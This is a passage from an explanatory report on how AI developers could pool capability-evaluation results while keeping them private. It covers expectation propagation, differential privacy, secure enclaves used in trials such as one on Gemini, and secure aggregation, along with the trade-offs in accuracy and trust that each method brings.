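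Another option is to send approximations of the likelihood and refine them over several rounds. This is how Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2014), in *Expectation propagation as a way of life*, propose analysing data that stay with their owners. A hub holds a normal approximation to the pooled posterior, made up of the prior and one factor for each developer. In each round:

1. The hub sends every developer the current approximation.
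2. A developer divides out its own factor, which leaves a summary of the prior and everyone else's data.
3. It uses this summary as the prior for an analysis of its own raw results.
4. It fits a normal distribution to the new posterior, divides by the summary from step 2 to get a new factor, and sends the hub the change.

They repeat this until the factors stop changing. For two parameters, each message contains five numbers.

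Repeated exchange lets each developer describe its likelihood near the pooled answer instead of near its own best estimate, which matters when successes are rare. In the earlier example, which pooled 20 failures with 4 successes in 20 runs, the hub estimated a 32% chance that the true rate was above 10%, instead of the correct 61%. The first developer's summary had a precision of about 530 around a mean of 4.5%, but its likelihood has a curvature of only about 25 near 10%. A simple version of the exchange, which matches the peak and curvature of the posterior, would settle on a bell curve centred at 10% with a standard deviation of 4.7 points. This would raise the estimated chance to 50%, which is still too low but much closer.

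Expectation propagation also suits developers with different models, because developers never have to share the parameters that belong only to them. Vehtari and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with 64 groups of 20 observations and 34 shared parameters. They divided the groups among 2 to 64 sites and compared the results with a full-data analysis. The method estimated the means well even with 64 sites, but it systematically underestimated the variances. The results were better overall with two sites, which is encouraging for a small pool of developers. But the method is not guaranteed to converge, and sites often have to apply only part of each update to keep it stable.

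Each extra round also gives the hub more information about a developer's likelihood. A dishonest hub could send false approximations to probe the likelihood in regions it chooses, much as the attacker did by choosing the lists of random numbers. Developers could limit this by agreeing on the number of rounds in advance and rejecting approximations that change suddenly.

### Adding noise to the summary

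Differential privacy limits what a summary can reveal about any single record. Before releasing the summary, the sender adds random noise, scaled so that changing one record would change the probability of any possible output by at most a factor of e^ε. This factor is about 1.1 when ε = 0.1 and about 2.7 when ε = 1, so a smaller ε gives more protection but requires more noise. The ε values of separate releases add up, so a developer that answers ten queries at ε = 0.1 each has used a total ε of 1. Capping the total prevents a receiver from averaging the noise away.

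Foulds, Geumlek and colleagues (2016), in *On the Theory and Practice of Privacy-Preserving Bayesian Data Analysis*, add noise to the counts of successes and failures used to estimate a success rate. Changing one result moves both counts by one, so with ε = 1 each count needs noise with a standard deviation of about 2.8. For A's 12 successes in 40 runs, this adds an error of about 5 percentage points to the success rate, on top of the 7 points from the small sample. The noise in the counts doesn't depend on the number of runs, so with 1,000 runs and the same success rate, the added error would be 0.2 points.

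Foulds and colleagues also calculated how much privacy is lost by releasing draws from the exact posterior. For a success rate between 0 and 1, the loss has no upper limit, because a draw of exactly 0 would rule out any dataset with a success. If the developer restricts the rate to between 5% and 95%, one draw has a privacy loss (ε) of up to 5.9. By simple addition, the loss from 10,000 draws could reach 59,000, which is no protection. Releasing noisy counts once is much better, because the receiver can then make as many draws as it likes with no further privacy loss.

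The receiver has to include the noise in its analysis. *Noise-Calibrated Inference from Differentially Private Sufficient Statistics in Exponential Families* (Asiaee and Pal, 2026) shows that the variance of an estimate is approximately the usual sampling variance plus a term for the noise. For A's 40 runs, the correct standard deviation is about 9 points. If B left out the noise and used 7, its 95% intervals would contain the true value only about 88% of the time.

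Stronger privacy makes this mistake much worse. In one of Asiaee and Pal's simulations, an analyst used noisy statistics from 1,000 observations to generate artificial data, then treated those data as real. The resulting 95% intervals contained the true value 68% of the time with ε = 1 and only 15% under the stronger privacy setting of ε = 0.1. Wider intervals that accounted for the noise contained it about 95% of the time in both cases. The noise exceeded the sampling error until the sample reached 5,000 observations for ε = 1, or 500 for ε = 2. Simple pass counts need less noise, but a success curve may need a lot, because a single run on a very long task can change the fit considerably.

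With small samples, even the result of a correct analysis may depend more on the receiver's prior than on the data. Kazan and Reiter (2024) give an example in *Bayesian Inference Under Differential Privacy With Bounded Data*, using the blood lead levels of 43 Egyptian police officers, about as many data points as A has runs. The true sample average was 32 micrograms per decilitre, with a standard deviation of 17. The noisy release gave an average of 34 and a standard deviation of 47. A prior centred on 12.5 and worth about one observation led to a posterior that peaked at about 16, much nearer the prior than the data. Kazan and Reiter also proved that a standard vague prior, which works without the noise, can fail to give a valid posterior once the noise is included.

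A more basic problem is that differential privacy can hide whether a patient was in a study or whether a model passed one particular run, but a developer mainly wants to hide its tasks, its methods and perhaps the strength of its model. The tasks and methods aren't in the summary. The model's strength is a property of all the runs together, and differential privacy is designed to preserve such properties. If the developer runs each task ten times, hiding the results of a whole task also takes ten times as much noise as hiding a single run.

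Noise may still help if a single result is sensitive, such as success on a task that closely resembles a real attack. *Incentives in Private Collaborative Machine Learning* (Sim, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a pool in which each member chooses its own level of privacy. Members send a mediator their noisy statistics, along with the number of data points and the distribution of the noise, so that the mediator can account for the noise. In return, they receive draws from a pooled posterior. Members that add more noise get less informative draws on average, which discourages them from adding more than they need. But the scheme doesn't hide the number of runs or check whether the statistics are true.

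### Computing on the raw results in secret

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate something from their private data without showing the data to one another. In the classic example, two millionaires find out which of them is richer without revealing their wealth. Developers could use this method to run the full-data analysis, so they wouldn't lose any correlations or need to assume that posteriors are bell-shaped.

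One way to do this is with a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that encrypts everything in its memory. The chip signs a fingerprint of the software it is running. Both parties inspect the software, check that the fingerprint matches, and only then send in their data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) used an enclave to test Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private prompts about topics such as weapons and cyberattacks. The prompts came from the benchmark organisation MLCommons, and the evaluation nonprofit AVERI graded the answers. The enclave hid the prompts from Google and the model's weights from AVERI. A second test used private prompts from Singapore's AI safety institute.

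This was a big step beyond an earlier trial by the UK AI Safety Institute, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), that trial used the old GPT-2 model and a public biology dataset as stand-ins for secret ones, and the evaluation took less than two hours once both were in the enclave. Computing overhead is no longer the main obstacle. Trask and colleagues put it at less than 5% and say that most of the delay comes from legal agreements and code review.

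No one in these trials pooled two developers' results, but the same equipment could do it. Each developer would send its raw results to the enclave, which would fit one statistical model to all of them and return only the posterior. The enclave could also check whether the model fits the data, which someone who receives only summaries can't do. If the developers included their transcripts, one grader could mark every run by the same rules. Fitting a success curve takes very little computing power, but grading thousands of long transcripts with a language model would take much more.

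The developers would still have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the cloud provider, which could break the protection if they worked together, and a flaw in the software could let data out. In the Gemini test, Google supplied the model and the cloud service and helped verify the enclave's fingerprint. AVERI accepted that it couldn't inspect all of the model's code, because some of it was proprietary. Competing developers would probably want a cloud provider that neither of them owns.

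An enclave also can't verify that the results it receives are real or complete. Running the evaluation inside the enclave, as Trask and colleagues did, would solve much of this problem. But their tests used prompts and answers, whereas a cyberattack evaluation may need a whole network of virtual machines for many hours. The largest models also need clusters of protected processors, which the team has not yet tried.

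With only two developers, A and B, secure computation doesn't keep A's likelihood private if B receives the pooled posterior for the parameters they share. B can recover A's likelihood by dividing out the agreed prior and its own likelihood. To prevent this, the enclave would have to release something less detailed, such as whether the estimate is above a capability threshold. With three or more developers, each one can recover only the combined likelihood of the others.

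For normal posteriors, a group of that size can get this protection without an enclave, because the hub needs only the sum of the developers' precision matrices and the sum of their precision-weighted means. Each pair of developers can agree on large random numbers, which one adds to its figures and the other subtracts from its own. These numbers hide each developer's figures from the hub but cancel in the total. The calculation keeps all the correlations within each developer's results. However, the hub can no longer compare the contributions, so nobody will notice if a serious mistake makes one developer's results disagree with the rest.
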